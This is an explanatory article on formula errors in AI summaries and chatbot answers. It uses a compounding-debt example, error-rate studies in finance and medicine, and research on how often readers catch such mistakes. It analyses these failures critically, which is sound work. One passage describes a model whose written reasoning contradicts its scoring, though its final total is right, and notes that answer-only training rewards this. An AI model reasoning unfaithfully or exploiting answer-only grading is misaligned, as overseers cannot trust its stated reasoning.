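# Formula Errors in AI Summaries That Lay Readers Miss

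## What is a formula error in an AI summary?

A formula error is a calculation mistake in which the idea and the numbers are right but the operation, formula or rule is wrong. For example, someone might ask how much a debt will grow. The answer could correctly use an interest calculation with the right balance and rate, but apply the formula for simple interest when the interest compounds. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search answers, make these errors, and many people who read the results have no training in the subject.

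An AI summary is a short answer or digest that a language model writes in a search page or chatbot and that people read in place of the sources. Search engines show it at the top of the page, apart from the usual list of links. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* found that 65% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes. In Pew's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% said they read them, 30% said they do not, and 10% were not sure.

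Google calls its AI summaries AI Overviews. A custom Gemini model writes them from web pages that the search system retrieves, with links to those pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all the queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 84% of those beginning with "how". So a person who types "how much will I owe" will probably get one. Xu et al. also cite a field experiment in which Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, which suggests that many people stop at the summary.

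A lay reader is someone without training in the subject of the summary. For example, a nurse can be a lay reader of a summary about loan terms.

### One debt, two formulas

Suppose a borrower owes $5,000 at 24% a year, compounded monthly, and makes no payments. The monthly rate is 24% divided by 12, or 2%. The lender adds each month's interest to the balance and charges the next month's interest on the larger sum. After n months the balance is 5,000 × 1.02ⁿ, or $6,341 after one year and $16,405 after five.

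Simple interest accrues only on the original $5,000. The total is 5,000 × (1 + 0.24 × years), which comes to $6,200 after one year and $11,000 after five.

The same mistake produces a larger error the longer the loan runs. The two formulas agree exactly after one month, at $5,100, and are $2 apart after two. After a year the simple-interest figure is $141 too low, about 2% of the correct total, and nobody with only a rough idea of that total would notice. The gap is about $1,600 after three years and $5,405 after five, a third of what the borrower owes.

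*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its first example of what it calls a formula application error. A model makes this error when it identifies the correct financial concept but applies an incorrect formula or contract rule. This was the most common kind of error in the wrong answers the researchers examined. Another example is treating a fixed fee as a balance on which interest builds up.

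### The same answer, wrong in other ways

An answer about the $5,000 debt can go wrong in at least four other ways.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Balance given after one year | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula error | Right concept and inputs, wrong operation, formula or rule (simple interest) | $6,200 | Knowledge of the rule |
| Arithmetic slip | Right formula and inputs, wrong calculation (two digits change places) | $6,431 | A second calculation |
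| Input error | Wrong number, unit or date in the right formula (21% in place of 24%) | $6,157 | The source |
| Omission | A missing fact or condition that matters to the reader (late fees for missed payments) | $6,341, with no word about fees | The source |
| Invented fact | A statement or source that the model made up (a law that stops interest after six months) | $5,631 | The source, or a search for the law |

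An arithmetic slip is the easiest error to catch if the summary shows its working, because anyone can type 5,000 × 1.02¹² into a calculator without knowing why that is the right formula. If the summary gives only the total, the reader has to supply the formula, which takes the same knowledge as catching a formula error.

Finding an input error takes reading rather than mathematics. For example, the card agreement may list a rate of 24% while the summary lists 21%. If the borrower typed the rate into a chatbot a moment earlier, the mismatch is visible in the conversation. An omission is harder to find in the source, because every statement in the summary is true and nothing in it points to the missing clause. Hiray and colleagues separate missing conditions (minimum fees, caps, timing rules) from formula errors, although a single answer can contain both.

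Xu and colleagues also audited Google's Overviews by comparing them with their sources. They split the text into 98,020 separate claims and used a language model to check each claim against the cited pages. A cited page contradicted 2.7% of the claims. Another 7.0% were labeled "omitted", which here means that the claim is in the summary but no cited page supports it, nearly the reverse of an omission in the table. A person who reads only the Overview can't see either problem. This kind of audit might not identify a formula error either. If a model calculated the $6,200 itself, the figure would probably appear on none of the cited pages and be labeled "omitted", with no indication that the formula was wrong.

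A lay reader can run the same checks on the simple-interest answer and miss the error. The arithmetic is right, since 24% of 5,000 is 1,200, and 5,000 plus 1,200 is 6,200. The $5,000 balance and 24% rate in the summary also match the agreement. The agreement includes the words "compounded monthly", but they reveal the error only to a reader who knows that they mean multiplying the balance by 1.02¹² instead of adding a flat 24%.

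### Where the distinction comes from

Mathematics teachers made much the same distinction long before language models. ACER's *Newman's error analysis* describes a method from the 1970s that divides solving a word problem into five stages: reading, comprehending, transforming, processing and encoding. Transforming means working out what mathematics the problem needs, and processing means carrying it out. Using simple interest for a compounding debt is a transforming error, while the answer of $6,431 is a processing error.

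In the study of accidents, the psychologist James Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* separates slips, where an action departs from a good plan, from mistakes, where the plan itself was inadequate. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems has made what Reason calls a rule-based mistake. If a junior doctor does not know that the dose needs adjusting, Reason calls the error a knowledge-based mistake.

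Reason's scheme depends on what the person intended, so it fits language models poorly, since it is unclear what an intention would be for a model. The scheme is awkward even for students, because a marker often cannot tell from a written solution why the student went wrong, as Ford, Gillard and Pugh point out in *Creating a Taxonomy of Mathematical Errors for Undergraduate Mathematics*. They sort errors by what is on the page, with "careless errors on simple calculations" under one code and "applying an inappropriate formula/method/theorem" under another. The same approach works for AI summaries that include the working, because readers can see which operation produced the figure.

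Researchers who classify the errors of language models also separate formula errors from calculation errors. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists nine error types, with separate entries for calculation error and formula confusion. Another entry covers a single wrong operator, such as a plus sign where a times sign belongs, which is a formula error in the broader sense. The prompt for sorting errors in *DeCoVec* (2026) has one category for "Concept/Formula Misuse" and another for calculation errors.

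### Borderline cases

Some errors are hard to classify as either input errors or formula errors. Credit cards often charge a higher rate for cash advances than for purchases. Suppose the $5,000 was a cash advance at 29.24%, a rate that appears in one of the questions Hiray and colleagues wrote, and the summary uses a purchase rate of 24%. With monthly compounding, the borrower owes $6,675 after a year, but the summary gives $6,341. Hiray and colleagues count this as a formula error, although it looks like an input error because the formula seems right and only the rate is wrong. Their choice is reasonable because the model copied the 24% accurately but took it from a clause that governs a different kind of transaction, so the mistake was in the rule for choosing the rate. If the model had miscopied 24% as 21%, that would be an input error.

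An outdated formula raises a similar problem. Suppose a lender changes how it calculates the minimum payment, and a summary uses last year's method. If only a percentage in the method changed, the summary contains an input error. If the method itself changed, say from a flat percentage to a percentage plus fees, the summary contains a formula error. This formula error is unusual because a reader could catch it by checking the current agreement, with no special knowledge. Ford and colleagues would probably call it misapplication of a good rule, their term for using a rule that is sound in another situation but does not fit this one.

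Hiray and colleagues note that card interest typically compounds daily. Daily compounding turns $5,000 into $6,356 after a year, $15 more than monthly compounding. Both figures come from the same formula with a different number of periods, so using the wrong period is best treated as an input error. But yearly compounding gives $6,200 after the first year, the same as simple interest, so someone who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the summary used the wrong period or the wrong formula. After five years, yearly compounding gives $14,658 and simple interest gives $11,000, so the reader can tell the two errors apart.

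Some wrong formulas give acceptable answers. In one of their questions, Hiray and colleagues ask how much cash a person can withdraw if $200 has to cover repayment in 15 days, with a 5% fee and a 29.24% annual rate. Their worked solution uses simple interest and gives $188. Daily compounding changes the result by about a cent. It would be pedantic to call simple interest an error here, though it would be wrong to use it over five years. Ford and colleagues also describe this case, in which a rule gives a good approximate solution that gets worse with repeated use.

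An answer contains a formula error only if it uses the right concept. *Can LLMs understand Math?* (2025) distinguishes a correct formula that is irrelevant to the question from a relevant formula that the model applies incorrectly. If a borrower asks what happens if they make no payments on the $5,000, and the model calculates the monthly payment needed to clear it, the model has misunderstood the question rather than made a formula error.

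### Being wrong and looking right

These categories do not describe how an answer looks to the reader. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, treat incorrectness and plausibility as separate dimensions of hallucination, the usual word for false output from a language model. They define plausibility as confidence, meaning that a response does not explicitly express uncertainty. They chose this definition because current models almost always write fluently, so fluency no longer distinguishes one output from another. A confident tone gives the reader no cue to check a wrong answer.

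The debt example shows that an answer's confidence is separate from its correctness. "You will owe $6,200" is wrong and confident. "Perhaps $6,200, but I am not sure how the interest works" is equally wrong, but it gives the borrower a reason to look further, and Kim and colleagues would not call it a hallucination. The correct answer, "you will owe $6,341", has the same tone as the confident wrong one. This distinction applies to formula errors too, but Kim and colleagues' error rates do not, because their experiments used short factual questions rather than calculations.

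An answer's plausibility depends on more than its tone. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds, and found that the evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and other qualities. They conclude that the failure arises partly from the text and partly from the reader's mental shortcuts. On their account, the same "$6,200" can be plausible to a first-time borrower and absurd to a loan officer. Kim's definition is practical because a researcher can apply it to the text alone, but explaining who notices an error also requires considering the reader.

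Visible working does not guarantee a correct answer either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an explanation can faithfully reflect the reasoning behind an incorrect answer. For example, "24% of $5,000 is $1,200, so the total is $6,200" may accurately describe how the AI got the figure, even if the total is wrong.

Lay readers may miss formula errors more often than other errors, but this needs to be tested. One reason to expect it is that readers can't find a formula error by redoing the arithmetic or checking the inputs against the source. If hardly anyone does either, though, arithmetic and input errors will also get through, and the difference may be small. Some lay readers also know how compounding works, so they may notice when a formula gets it wrong.

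A fair test would plant errors of each kind (seeded errors) in otherwise correct answers, keep the errors similar in size, and measure the share of each kind that readers notice (the detection rate). It would also need fully correct answers to measure false alarms, because a reader who rejects every answer would catch every error.

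## How often do AI systems make formula errors?

In tests of financial and medical calculation, between about 2% and about 80% of answers contain a formula error, depending on the questions and the model. Someone who relies on the answers needs to know this rate, but researchers usually report the share of wrong answers that contain a formula error. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and 7 of those wrong answers contain a formula error. The share is then 70%, while the rate is 7%. A better model might get only two questions wrong, both because of the formula, so its share would be 100% and its rate 2%.

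### Credit card questions

Hiray and colleagues wrote 1,800 questions about real credit card agreements from issuers such as American Express and Discover. The question writers had training in finance or machine learning, and the work took about ten months. A typical question takes three calculation steps to answer and asks about an amount such as a fee, an interest charge or a minimum payment. In the main test, each model received the question and the full agreement, which was usually about 9,000 words long.

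Eleven models answered the questions twice, first by reasoning step by step in words and then by writing a short program that a computer ran. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 79% when answers within 5% of the right figure counted as correct, and from 61% to 72% when the tolerance was 0.2%. The best models at the 5% tolerance were GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B (an OpenAI model that anyone can download), which all scored about 79% when they wrote programs.

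The researchers then examined 50 wrong answers, all from GPT-OSS-120B. They found formula errors in 35 (70%) and missed conditions, such as a minimum fee, in 27 (54%). Nine answers included unnecessary steps and four answered a different question. Only seven (14%) had numerical errors, mostly arithmetic slips or miscounted days.

The 50 answers have 82 labels between them, so some have more than one. At least 12 must have had both a formula error and a missed condition, which leaves at most 23 with only the formula error of the two. The 35 formula errors also include wrong contract rules, which the study does not count separately. Hiray and colleagues labelled the answers themselves and do not report how often two people chose the same label. They warn that people in financial difficulty face the highest risk from these errors, but they did not test whether readers would notice them.

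The 70% figure is the share of wrong answers that contained a formula error. GPT-OSS-120B got between 21% and 30% of all the questions wrong, depending on the tolerance and on whether it wrote a program. If the 70% share holds for all of those wrong answers, it made formula errors on about 15% to 21% of all the questions. This estimate is rough because, with a random sample of 50, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

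The rate would also change with the mix of questions. Hiray and colleagues analyzed which features of a question were associated with wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B. Comparisons, such as working out which of two fees applies, had the largest effect, cutting the odds of a correct answer by 74%. If the model would otherwise have an 80% chance of getting a question right, a comparison lowers that to about 51%. Each extra calculation step was associated with 39% higher odds of a correct answer. This fits the small number of arithmetic slips, since the model had more trouble choosing between rules than carrying out a long calculation.

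An AI search summary might do worse than these models, because it may use excerpts from a document rather than the whole text. Hiray and colleagues tested this on 140 of their questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 85.5% with the full agreement and 80.1% with eight retrieved excerpts, which sometimes left out a condition or exception. The difference is about eight questions, so this is weak evidence.

### Why other finance studies give different answers

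In *FinanceReasoning*, Tang, E and colleagues (2025) graded the difficulty of 2,238 finance questions by the length and complexity of the program needed to solve them. They then sorted 80 wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The table gives the shares they found and the rates calculated by combining those shares with the model's accuracy at each difficulty level.

| Difficulty | Answers wrong | Formula errors: share of wrong answers | Formula errors: rate | Calculation errors: share of wrong answers | Calculation errors: rate |
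|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10.8% | 5% (1 of 20) | 0.5% | 45% (9 of 20) | 4.9% |
| Medium | 10.2% | 30% (6 of 20) | 3.1% | 40% (8 of 20) | 4.1% |
| Hard | 14.7% | 35% (14 of 40) | 5.1% | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 5.5% |

Formula errors become much more common as the questions get harder, while calculation errors stay at about 4% to 6% of answers. The size of the increase is uncertain because the formula error rate for easy questions depends on a single answer. Across the whole test, the formula error rate is about 2%, compared with 15% to 21% on credit card questions.

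One reason for the gap is that Tang and colleagues' questions state everything needed for the solution, so the model has to choose a formula but doesn't have to search a contract for the clause that applies. Credit card agreements contain several interest rates and many exceptions, so the model has more chances to pick the wrong rule.

The labels differ too. Tang and colleagues gave each wrong answer one label, although they note that some answers had several errors, so an answer with both a formula error and a rounding error could count only once. Their calculation category also includes wrong units, signs and percentage formats. DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs for these answers and a computer did the arithmetic, so many of the "calculation errors" were probably not arithmetic slips.

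Rounding matters more in *XFINBENCH* (Zhang, Cao and Liao, 2025), which uses questions from graduate finance textbooks. The paper examines 400 calculation answers from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, sampled from all its answers rather than only the wrong ones. In 55.2% of them, the reasoning was correct and had no rounding error or misused formula. The other 44.8% combines incorrect reasoning, rounding errors and misused formulas, so it is not a formula error rate.

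Zhang and colleagues name rounding as the main problem in calculation questions. This finding partly reflects how closely an answer had to match the correct figure. On questions without tables, o1 gave exactly the right figure 34.2% of the time but came within 0.5% of it 62.0% of the time. Many of its answers were therefore very slightly off, as they would be if it had rounded during the calculation. Misused formulas were more common in answers with faulty reasoning. For example, o1 had the right concept when it valued an American option, but it left out the rule that distinguishes this type, which is that the holder can exercise the option at any time before it expires.

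Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena (2026) disagree most clearly. In *CIFQA*, they conclude that unreliable arithmetic is the main weakness of language models in finance. They gave chatbots formulas, the bank's rate tables and detailed instructions, and asked them about fixed deposits, which are savings accounts with a set term and interest rate. On 101 calculation questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84%, Gemini 3 scored 70% and GPT-5.3 scored 45%.

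Parekh and colleagues count every answer that is more than one rupee off as an "arithmetic hallucination". They explicitly include wrong interest rates, compounding mistakes and misapplied financial rules. Their arithmetic hallucination rate is 100% minus accuracy, so it does not separate arithmetic errors from formula errors.

Suppose a deposit of 100,000 rupees earns 7% a year and the bank pays interest for 91 days. The interest is 1,745 rupees if the rules use a 365-day year and 1,740 if they use a 366-day year. A model that divides by the wrong number of days has applied the wrong rule, though its arithmetic may be correct. Parekh and colleagues would still call the answer an arithmetic hallucination, while a test with a 5% tolerance would mark it correct.

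In another experiment, they built a system in which a language model interprets the question and fixed programs do the calculation. It scored 95.5%. They then switched off parts of it one at a time, and the largest drop came from removing the part that handles interest periods crossing year boundaries, including leap years. Without it, the system answered only 12 of the 25 relevant questions correctly, although programs still did the arithmetic. This shows that a missing rule can cause many wrong answers without any arithmetic error, but it doesn't reveal why the chatbots failed.

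### Medical calculations

Doctors use standard formulas to estimate quantities such as kidney function, and scoring rules to judge how ill a patient is. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models perform on these tasks. The researchers started with MedCalc-Bench, an existing test in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a result. They removed 108 faulty or outdated cases, leaving 940.

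The original scoring checked only whether the final answer was close enough to the correct one, usually within 5%. Wang and colleagues had another language model separately check the formula, the values taken from the notes, the arithmetic and the final answer. An answer passed only if all four were correct. With this scoring, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

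The drop of 19 percentage points includes more than hidden formula errors, so it should not be read as their rate. The new method also catches wrong inputs and arithmetic slips, and it is much stricter about the final number. An answer with two decimal places has to be within 0.005 of the right figure, so some answers that use the correct formula would fail because of minor rounding differences.

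Wang and colleagues' formula category is close to what the credit card study calls a formula error. It covers formulas that do not suit the patient, and correct formulas that the model distorts by inventing, omitting or misplacing terms, coefficients or operators. They use a separate category for leaving out a required adjustment for sex, age or another characteristic, such as the factor of 0.85 for women in a kidney function formula.

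For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the AI judge recorded 757 formula errors and 426 arithmetic errors across the 940 cases. If each case counts at most once, about 81% of cases had a formula error. This figure depends on the judge, which agreed with medical experts about formula errors only 73% of the time in a check of 46 answers. Human non-experts agreed with the experts 89% of the time.

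In one version of another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model wrote a program but had to recall the formula itself, and 74% of its answers were wrong. The formula was the first step to fail in 72% of those wrong answers, or about 54% of all answers. When the researchers supplied the formula, that rate fell to about 7% of all answers.

Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, also found that formulas were the main difficulty. Their Chinese-language test has 709 medical calculation tasks. The best model without special training, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 31.1%. The paper reports that when models had no extra help, most failures came from recalling or applying a formula or rule incorrectly, but it gives no counts. If that was also true of Qwen3-235B-A22B's failures, more than a third of its answers contained such an error.

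These rates may not carry over to ordinary medical questions. Mao and colleagues generated their cases by computer, and at least one gives an absurd blood sodium level of 1,793.74, more than ten times the normal level. They also tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Wang and colleagues tested mainly small models.

### When a correct answer hides a wrong formula

One case from Wang and colleagues shows why checking the final answer is not enough. A 57-year-old man with diabetes had very high blood sugar, which can make the measured sodium level misleadingly low. The model had to correct the level from his measured sodium of 127 and his glucose of 527. The right formula was:

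127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2

The model instead calculated:

127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4

It used the wrong coefficient and didn't subtract 100. The first error alone would have made the result 3.4 too low, and the second 2.4 too high. Together they partly canceled out, leaving the answer 1.8 too low. The original test accepted anything from 130.4 to 144.1, so the answer passed.

The simple-interest error on the $5,000 debt would pass the same kind of check after one year, when the result is only about 2% too low and falls within a 5% tolerance. After two years, the wrong formula gives $7,400 instead of $8,042, which is 8% too low and would be marked wrong. A benchmark with mostly short loans could therefore report few errors even if the model used simple interest every time.

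A strict tolerance helps, but it also marks answers wrong for harmless rounding. In the credit card study, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points when the tolerance widened from 0.2% to 5%. Some of the additional answers counted as correct may contain formula errors and others may only be rounded differently, but the scores alone do not distinguish the two.

A model can misstate a rule even when its final answer is exactly right. Mao and colleagues had a model calculate CURB-65, a pneumonia score that gives one point for each of five signs of severe illness. The question gave a blood urea nitrogen level above 19, which earns a point. The model misstated the threshold as 20, wrote that the patient might not reach it, and awarded the point anyway. It also wrote that the patient's blood pressure did not meet the criterion, but then gave a point for it. The total of 3 was correct.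 Mao and colleagues present this response as an example of strong reasoning, and their training method would reward it because the method scores only the final answer.

Scoring errors can also make models look worse than they are. Tang and colleagues checked four older finance datasets and revised between 10% and 30% of the questions, usually because the wording was ambiguous or the official answer was wrong. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 71% to 83.5% after the revision, even though the marking was stricter. Some "formula errors" in other studies may also be due to faulty answer keys.

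### Newer models and everyday summaries

The evidence on how quickly formula errors are declining is indirect. On Wang and colleagues' equation questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 8%, while Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size, scored 38%. Progress looks slower on credit card questions. When the models wrote programs, Llama 3.3 scored 76% and the much newer GPT-5 scored 79%. These are overall scores, so we can't tell from them whether formula errors fell faster or slower than other errors. The studies predate the leading models of late 2026, whose error rates could be much lower.

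Tests of everyday AI summaries do not show how often formula errors occur either. Google's AI Overviews scored 85% and later 91% in a 2026 accuracy test, but the test did not cover formulas, and Google objected to it.

Formula errors are probably far less common across all AI summaries than in the calculation tests, because most summaries do not need a calculation. But for someone who asks how much a debt will cost, the error rate among summaries with calculations matters more. That rate probably depends on whether the question involves one familiar formula or a choice between several contract rules.

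## Which errors do readers catch, and which do they miss?

Readers seem to catch far more errors when asked to judge an answer than when using it to get something done. In one experiment, people learning statistics from a chatbot had about a 15% chance of reporting its errors. In another, engineering students judged solutions one at a time and rejected 92% of the wrong ones. Neither figure is a detection rate for formula errors alone.

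Studies like these can measure whether readers check an answer at all, whether they notice an error when they check, and whether they can say what is wrong. One borrower might accept the $6,200 figure for the compounding debt without checking it. Another might check it by adding 24% to $5,000, get $6,200 and miss the error. A third might think $6,200 sounds too low but not know why, and so be unable to correct it.

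### Learners with a faulty chatbot

The experiment closest to everyday use comes from *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help, consult an online textbook or use search engines. Every response had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

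Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who ran into errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Each error concerned the topic the learner was studying at the time. In statistics, an error could be a wrong formula, such as one that divides by the number of observations instead of one less than that number. But the 15% covers all the errors together, so the rate for formula errors could be higher or lower.

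Some learners probably noticed errors without reporting them, so the 15% is best read as a reporting rate. Even if everyone who reported an error then solved the problem, they would account for at most 15 of the 25 to 30 percentage points of accuracy. The other 10 to 15 points must have come from learners who answered correctly without successfully reporting an error. They may have already known the material, believed the textbook over the chatbot or guessed well. Other learners may have sensed that something was wrong and still missed the problem.

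The drop in accuracy most likely happened mainly because learners believed the chatbot. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers did not assign people to groups fully at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But those differences probably don't explain most of a gap of at least 30 percentage points on the same problems.

People who had used chatbots less, and people whose first language was not English, were less likely to report errors. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell more for participants who knew less statistics beforehand and for female participants. The result for prior knowledge matters most here, because lay readers usually have little of it.

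### Engineering students asked to judge

The engineering students did much better. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, surveyed 38 of them at Duke University. All had studied, or were studying, mechanics or electricity and magnetism. Each student saw four multiple-choice physics questions with GPT-5.1's answers and brief explanations, marked each solution as correct or incorrect, and rated their confidence.

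| Solution shown | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, correct | 26 | 12 |

Together, the students accepted wrong solutions 6 times out of 76 (7.9%) and rejected correct ones 16 times out of 76 (21.1%). These counts contradict a passage in the paper that describes the students as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones.

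Training is one likely reason the engineering students' results differed from those of the statistics learners. The engineering students had studied this kind of physics in class, so they were not lay readers of it. They could solve the problem themselves and compare answers, whereas the statistics learners were using the chatbot to learn how to solve it.

The tasks also differed. Students in the survey had to judge every solution, and they had already been asked how confident they were at detecting hallucinations, so they had good reason to expect some. A student who guessed at random would still have rejected half of the wrong solutions, whereas a learner who did nothing in the statistics experiment would have reported no errors.

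Even the 92% is weak evidence of how often students reject wrong solutions in general, because they saw only two. If Deutsch and Oca had added a third that fooled half the students, the false acceptance rate would have risen from 7.9% to about 22%. Both errors were also conceptual mistakes in multiple-choice questions, not wrong operations in a calculation.

The false alarms would matter more outside the survey, where usually fewer than half of the answers are wrong. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, a reader with the same rejection rates would reject about 9 of the wrong answers and 19 of the 90 correct ones. Two-thirds of the rejected answers would be correct, which would make such caution tiring to keep up.

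Deutsch and Oca also found that students who used AI more often did worse (a correlation of −0.36), whereas in the statistics experiment, people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. These results appear to conflict, but the studies measured different things. Deutsch and Oca's correlation covered all four judgments, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions, so the frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. With 38 students, the true correlation could also be much weaker.

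A study of programming falls between these two experiments. Deutsch and Oca cite work by Kabir and colleagues in which participants missed errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from Stack Overflow in nearly 40% of cases.

### Do readers check at all?

Many people who see an AI summary don't open the pages behind it. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes a 2025 study by Pew Research Center in which people who saw a Google AI summary were about half as likely to click a result link. A quarter of them ended their browsing session at the summary, although some would presumably have stopped anyway.

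Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. Someone may click to read more about a topic without comparing the source with the summary, and a borrower can check a summary about credit card interest without clicking, by looking at their own copy of the card agreement. Still, a reader who neither clicks nor has the source at hand can catch an error only from what they already know.

The statistics learners often didn't check the chatbot's answers, even though they had good reason to. Some compared an answer with their own knowledge and looked it up only if the two conflicted. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a borrower who believes that 24% interest means adding 24% a year would see no conflict in the $6,200 answer and would miss the formula error. Other learners assumed that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. Stevens Institute of Technology reports that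 learners who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported errors more often.

People also miss errors in their own work when they check it only if something seems wrong. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), a review of research on human error and spreadsheets, describes a 1984 study by Allwood of students solving mathematical problems. The students sometimes rechecked their work because they suspected a mistake, and sometimes as a precaution. The precautionary checks often found errors that the other checks had missed.

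Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Of the 96 useful comments, 46% mentioned verification, such as looking in a textbook or running the code. The rest described judging the response itself, usually by noticing that it seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. The simple-interest answer shows none of these signs to someone who doesn't know how the debt grows.

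About 30% of the comments on verification involved going back to the same model, for example by repeating the question to see whether the answer changed. This can expose a guess, but not an error that the model makes every time. Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 mechanics questions 100 times, and for two of them it chose the same wrong answer every time.

People's reports of their own caution may also be unreliable. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) read AI summaries alongside user reviews, and most said they were skeptical of the summaries. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. The study concerns influence on decisions, not errors, but it gives reason to doubt surveys in which people say they don't take AI answers at face value.

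### Inaccurate medical answers

Most readers of medical answers have no independent way to judge them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied how 300 non-experts rated such answers. They took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

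In one question, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. The AI said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who saw only the AI's answer would have no obvious reason to question it.

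On average, participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and they were about as willing to follow the AI's advice. In a separate part of the study, people said they understood the low-accuracy answers slightly better than the doctors' answers (4.56 against 4.32 on a five-point scale).

These ratings show how people judge an inaccurate answer when nobody has told them to look for errors. They are not detection rates, because the participants did not try to verify the answers and a low-accuracy answer was not always wrong. An answer counted as low accuracy even if one physician rated it accurate and the other three chose "maybe". The answers were also general medical advice without calculations, so the study can't show how a patient would react to a wrong dose formula.

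Some medical training does not seem to be enough to protect readers from misleading AI explanations. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct explanations did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation.

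The students' confidence was not a reliable sign of whether their answers were right. Similarly, Deutsch and Oca found that several of the engineering students were highly confident when they accepted a wrong solution. If this holds for lay readers, asking them "are you sure?" would not reveal who has missed an error.

### When the reader has already seen the original

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether people catch errors in a summary of something they have just seen for themselves. Participants watched a short video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read either an accurate or a misleading AI summary of it. They then took a recognition test on what had happened in the video.

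*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that 84% of people who read an accurate summary remembered the key detail correctly, compared with 45% of those who read a misleading one. The effect held whether readers thought a person or an AI had written the text, according to Khusainov's 2026 report for the Russian site Medical Insider.

The test measured memory, so it doesn't show how many people noticed the discrepancy as they read. Some may have noticed it and kept their own version, which would help explain the 45%. For the others, the summary appears to have replaced the memory they needed to catch the mistake. Participants also couldn't replay the video during the test, whereas a borrower can usually reopen the card agreement. The result applies best to readers who rely on memory, such as someone who read the agreement months ago and now reads a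 summary of it.

The misleading summaries in the experiment contained factual errors and involved no calculation. Sim, Eiger and Kohno also looked at what AI systems leave out by having two consumer systems summarize this clip and a nearly identical one. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Someone who had watched the video would probably notice the omission, but someone who had only the summary would have no way to know there had been a collision.

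### Detection by kind of error

Research on spreadsheets, most of it from before 2008, offers the most direct comparison between formula errors and other kinds. Panko drew on studies in which people built or tested spreadsheets to give a rough detection rate for each type of error. The table matches his types to the terms used for AI summaries.

| Panko's type | Spreadsheet example | Nearest kind of error in an AI summary | Detection rate |
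|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | Mistyping a number, pointing to the wrong cell | Input error | 85% to 99% |
| Formula error | Using the wrong method, or writing the right one incorrectly | Formula error | 40% to 60% |
| Modeling error | Misunderstanding what the spreadsheet is for, leaving something out | Omission, or an answer to the wrong question | About 0% |

People caught nearly all the slips, about half the formula errors and almost none of the modeling errors. This supports the idea that formula errors are harder to catch than wrong numbers, and suggests that omissions are harder still. The collision that nobody could infer from the summaries is consistent with this. The table has no row for arithmetic slips, because a spreadsheet does its own arithmetic, and no row for invented facts.

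These rates don't apply directly to lay readers of AI summaries. Some come from people building a spreadsheet, who may notice a mistyped number as they type it, while a reader sees only the finished answer. People inspecting a spreadsheet can also click on any cell to see its formula, but an AI summary may give only the total.

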